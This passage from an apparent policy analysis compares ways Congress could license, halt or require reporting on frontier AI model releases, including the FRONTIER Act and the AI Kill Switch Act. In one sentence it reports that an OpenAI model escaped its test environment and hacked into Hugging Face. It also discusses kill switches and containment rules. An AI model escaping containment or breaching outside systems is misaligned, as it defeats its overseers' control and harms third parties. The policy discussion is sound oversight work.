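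Some customers pulled back in those first weeks. According to The Standard's summary of the executives' declarations, one partner replaced Claude with a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the "situation" with the Pentagon, and talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions were also in trouble. Anthropic was asking for an injunction, so it had an interest in describing the harm fully, but the government did not dispute the evidence that contractors were reconsidering their use of Claude.

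This supports Tillipman's premise about the supply chain, but the customers were reacting to a public attack on a supplier, and an ordinary contract term would alarm them much less. A frontier developer may also refuse a testing requirement that a small contractor has to pass on, and the contractor would then have to use another model or give up the federal work. Contractors can put real pressure on a developer only when a rival offers a comparable model on the government's terms.

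Current sales also understate what federal business is worth. Anthropic's public sector revenue was running four times as high in January as in December, and the company projected that it would reach several billion dollars within five years. A developer that expects such growth might accept a term that costs more than this year's federal profit. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the exclusion could cause "material revenue losses" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026) and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026).

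Under the export order in June, Anthropic could not keep selling Fable 5 by giving up one customer or building a government version, so private users around the world lost the model along with federal ones. The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, the controls lasted less than three weeks, and the company's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. A year-long order would have cost far more, and the fear of one can influence other companies. A commentator told Fortune (2026) in June that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

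### Developers with no federal business

Purchase terms give the government almost no influence over a developer that sells it nothing and does not depend on its contractors, such as a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for free. If an American contractor builds the model into a product for an agency, the contractor has to meet the agency's terms or choose another model. The publisher loses no revenue either way because it didn't charge for the download. Even a rule against using Chinese models anywhere in a contractor's business would not stop other Americans from running the copies they already have.

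Purchase terms can still affect a company that publishes its model weights. Nvidia does so, but it also wants federal business and lobbied over the GSA's clause. A start-up that sells a companion chatbot to consumers may have no interest in federal business. It can then ignore purchase terms if it trains its own model, but if it rents one from OpenAI or Google, it gets whatever changes they make to their commercial models to satisfy the government.

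Officials who relied on purchasing to control releases would therefore have the most influence over large American developers, many of which already let the government test their models, and the least over foreign laboratories that publish their models' weights.

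## What Congress could enact

Congress could make it unlawful to release a covered model without a license, which would cover even developers that sell nothing to the government. The requirement would not stop a laboratory in China from posting model weights on a server there, but it could apply to American companies that host those weights.

### The parts of a release license

Congress could bar anyone from releasing a covered model until an agency approves it. That central provision could be one sentence, but deciding how the agency must use its power would be harder.

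Congress would have to say which models need a license. It could set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. But training methods improve, so a later model may be just as capable with less computing power. A threshold based on capabilities would match the danger more closely, but nobody would know whether a model was covered until it had been tested.

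The statute also needs a ground for refusing a license. The standard could be whether a model is dangerous at all, whether its risks outweigh its benefits, or whether it helps criminals more than existing tools do. Anthropic and the Commerce Department never settled which of these standards applied to Fable 5.

A deadline for the agency is of little use unless Congress says what happens when the agency misses it. A short-staffed office could hold back every new model if a missed deadline counted as a refusal, but treating it as approval could let a developer release a dangerous model because the testers ran out of time. Congress could instead make the agency ask a judge for any extension, which would also help the law survive a free speech challenge.

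People may discover a model's dangers only after its release, so the agency would need an emergency power to suspend it. Congress could guard against abuse by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a prompt appeal to a court. It would also have to decide whether the agency should be led by a cabinet secretary, who answers to the president, or by a commission whose members serve fixed terms.

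### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

Mark and Scher suggest three existing systems as models for AI licensing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors.

| | Aircraft | Drugs | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Each design, and the factory that copies it | Each new drug, for stated uses | Construction and operation of each reactor |
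| Standard | Meets the FAA's safety rules | Safe, with substantial evidence that it works | Adequate protection of public health and safety |
| Who decides | FAA, with much of the checking done by manufacturers' staff | FDA | A five-member commission |
| Deadline | None fixed by statute | 180 days by statute, though reviews often take longer | Traditionally none; a 2025 executive order called for 18 months |
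| Emergency power | Ground a fleet at once | Suspend approval over an "imminent hazard" | Order a shutdown at once |
| Disclosure | Safety directives are public, most design data is not | Reviews of approved drugs, without trade secrets | Most of the application, without security details |
| Appeal | Federal appeals court, for some orders after a transport safety board | Agency hearing, then federal appeals court | Agency hearing, then federal appeals court |

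Aircraft certification suits a product that a company designs once and copies many times. A manufacturer needs approval for major changes to a certified design, and an AI agency could likewise approve a base model and then review only its major updates. But the FAA has standards for how much load a wing must bear, and nobody has an equally settled measure of how reliably a model must refuse to help with an attack. The FAA can also ground every aircraft of one type, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, whereas no agency could find every copy of a model's weights. The 737 MAX also shows the risk of delegating certification, since Boeing employees had done much of that work on the FAA's behalf.

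The FDA's sequence of increasingly large trials resembles a staged release, in which a few trusted partners get a model before the public does. But the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. A drug's formula also stays the same after approval, while a developer may update a hosted model every few weeks. The FDA requires advance approval for major manufacturing changes and accepts later notice of minor ones. An AI agency could treat model updates the same way, but it could not control what people do to weights they have downloaded.

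Congress could follow nuclear licensing and require one permit to train a model and another to release it, which would let regulators act before the model is finished. A release license alone would miss dangers that arise inside the company. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactors to have accident prevention features, and Mark and Scher think a similar rule could require AI developers to isolate a model from outside networks and prevent theft of its weights. The NRC's pace would suit AI much less well. A review of several years delays only a small part of the working life of a reactor, which can run for decades, but a frontier model may be out of date within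 a year.

Mark and Scher expect slow rulemaking to be the largest obstacle to AI licensing. Congress could avoid some of the delay by writing the main standards into the statute, but it would then have to amend the law whenever those standards became outdated.

### The FRONTIER Act

Each of the House bills below would let officials halt a model, require developers to report on it, or both, but none would create a release license.

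| Proposal | Permission before release | Power to halt | Duty to report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes, Commerce | Yes | In a House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Yes, Homeland Security | Yes | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | No | Yes | Introduced in the House |
| Senate negotiators' plan | Not settled | Yes, including power to block a release | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | Talks stalled in September |

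Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A new under secretary of commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it, so the law could miss a dangerous model that a developer trained more efficiently.

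The bill would require developers of covered models to publish a report on each model by the time they release it, and to tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest developers would need continuous assessment by a government-licensed private organization, though the models themselves would not need a license.

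One provision of the bill would require a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a release license, the bill gives officials no power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe, and a company that had filed could launch without waiting for an answer.

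The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Because the power covers development, the secretary could act before a model is released.

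An order would work in two stages:

- **Provisional order:** This lasts up to 45 days. The secretary must first let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government has to show adequate evidence for the order.
- **Final order:** This requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make new findings each time. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

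Violators would face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators up to ten years in prison.

These rules improve on the June letter because they would have required Lutnick to describe the danger, show Anthropic his evidence at the hearing and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. But Anthropic could have challenged a provisional order in court only by claiming that the law itself, or the secretary's power under it, was unconstitutional. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown could end before a judge could consider whether the evidence was sound. The secretary also has to publish an order only once it is final.

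The bill partly settles which standard applies. It excludes risks from information people can already get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. That exclusion would not cover Anthropic's main defense of Fable 5, that other public models could do the same things. The company could still argue under another part of the definition that such help was already "publicly available".

The emergency power would also be exclusive. No official, including the president, could use another law to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Read literally, this clause could bar a purchase term that delays a vendor's commercial releases for that reason. But an official could avoid it by giving a different reason, such as the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June.

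### The other proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require covered developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Lieu describes a shutdown as the last resort. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model above a computing threshold, and a company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

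A developer can keep a switch for a model on its own servers but not for copies that other people have downloaded. Unless Congress exempts published weights, the duty to keep a switch could therefore stop large developers from publishing their most powerful models.

Moran has also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. The act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious cases.

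Senators have discussed something closer to a release license. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). A company could challenge a decision in federal court. The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

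The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it is unclear whether developers would have to wait for approval or could launch unless officials objected. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was uncertain whether a bill would appear before the November election.

In October Politico obtained a confidential legislative draft by Anthropic. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures. Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold because, by its own account, the Fable 5 bypass fell far short of that level of harm.

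### Proposals to limit the power

Many people who want the government to be able to block model releases also want protection against officials misusing that power. In an essay published days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky. Amodei also asked for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", according to Rozenshtein.

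Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to override the president. These limits would apply regardless of which legal authority officials used, and would cover open models. The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act is narrower, covering only actions based on imminent catastrophic risk.

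Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants a permanent review agency. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a mandatory 30-day review before release, with outside validation and written findings. For an acute threat, the agency could carry out a 72-hour review and impose a temporary order, but would then have 30 days to justify the order in writing. He would match the remedy to the danger:

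| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required fixes |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order and classified review |

Fable 5 belonged in the first row by Anthropic's account of the events in June, and in one of the last two by the administration's. Rasser's scheme would have required someone other than Anthropic or the commerce secretary to check the evidence, though the scheme alone would not have settled the disagreement.

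Opponents of licensing worry about delay. Rasser answers that companies already test models before release, so the government could work alongside them and add little waiting time. That depends on reviewers accepting unfinished models, but officials running the current voluntary framework have asked for models as close to launch as possible. Staffing is also a problem, since Rasser puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at roughly 30 people, with about $30 million in total funding since 2024. With so few reviewers, a 30-day limit would lead to either hurried approvals or a queue.

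**Capture** means that an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) favor more regulation but accept that heavy rules can protect established companies from new competitors. Rasser argues that the present system is already worse, because Amazon's chief executive set off the June shutdown with a private report to the treasury secretary. He proposes published findings, competing evaluators, limits on staff moving between the agency and industry, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. These measures would help against private lobbying, but a small developer might still struggle to pay for a review that a large one could easily afford.

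**Political abuse** is harder to prevent by statute. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders after consulting an under secretary whom he appoints and can overrule. Rasser prefers leaders with fixed, staggered terms, but a fixed term did not stop Trump from dismissing Nuclear Regulatory Commission member Christopher Hanson in June 2025, four years early. Court review and automatic expiry of orders would probably protect developers better than fixed terms, because neither depends on who runs the agency.

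Some advocates of regulation think the House bills leave too much to companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose the risk thresholds in their safety frameworks, subject to federal minimum requirements. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The organization's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that no independent market for such audits exists yet, so the government would have to conduct them at first.

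### Europe, China and the states

The European Union lets companies launch general-purpose models without prior approval. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks, test the models against attack and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties, including by restricting a model's access to the EU market. This power resembles the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act more than a release license.

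China has a release license. Public AI services must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They see this as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The Chinese system also checks political content, so it is weaker evidence that an agency can quickly test for hacking or biological dangers.

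American states do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before releasing a frontier model and to disclose critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and will require published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that passed were close to existing industry practice and that stricter ones failed.

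The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. It would probably displace much of these three laws, though courts would have to decide what "new" means. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for the AI they buy. The groups that wrote to the Senate want a federal minimum that states can exceed.

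### A purchasing standard set by statute

Congress could instead bar agencies from buying a frontier model until government testers have examined it. A statute would avoid the dispute over how much the Procurement Act lets a president demand. It could also set one test for all agencies and let them share the result. Rasser credits FedRAMP with speeding up federal adoption of cloud services in this way.

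Congress would have to decide whether the standard covered only the product an agency buys or everything the vendor releases. The narrower version would be easy to defend in court, and some vendors might voluntarily apply it to their commercial models, as some did with the accessibility rules in Section 508. The broader version would put more pressure on vendors, but it would raise the free speech problem of using a contract to control what other customers can read.

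Even the broader version would not cover developers with no federal sales, and a developer that has them could give them up and release an untested model the same day. The government also could not suspend a dangerous model that private customers were already using. The Remote Access Security Act would cover only foreigners' access. To stop a dangerous model from reaching Americans, Congress would have to add an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.
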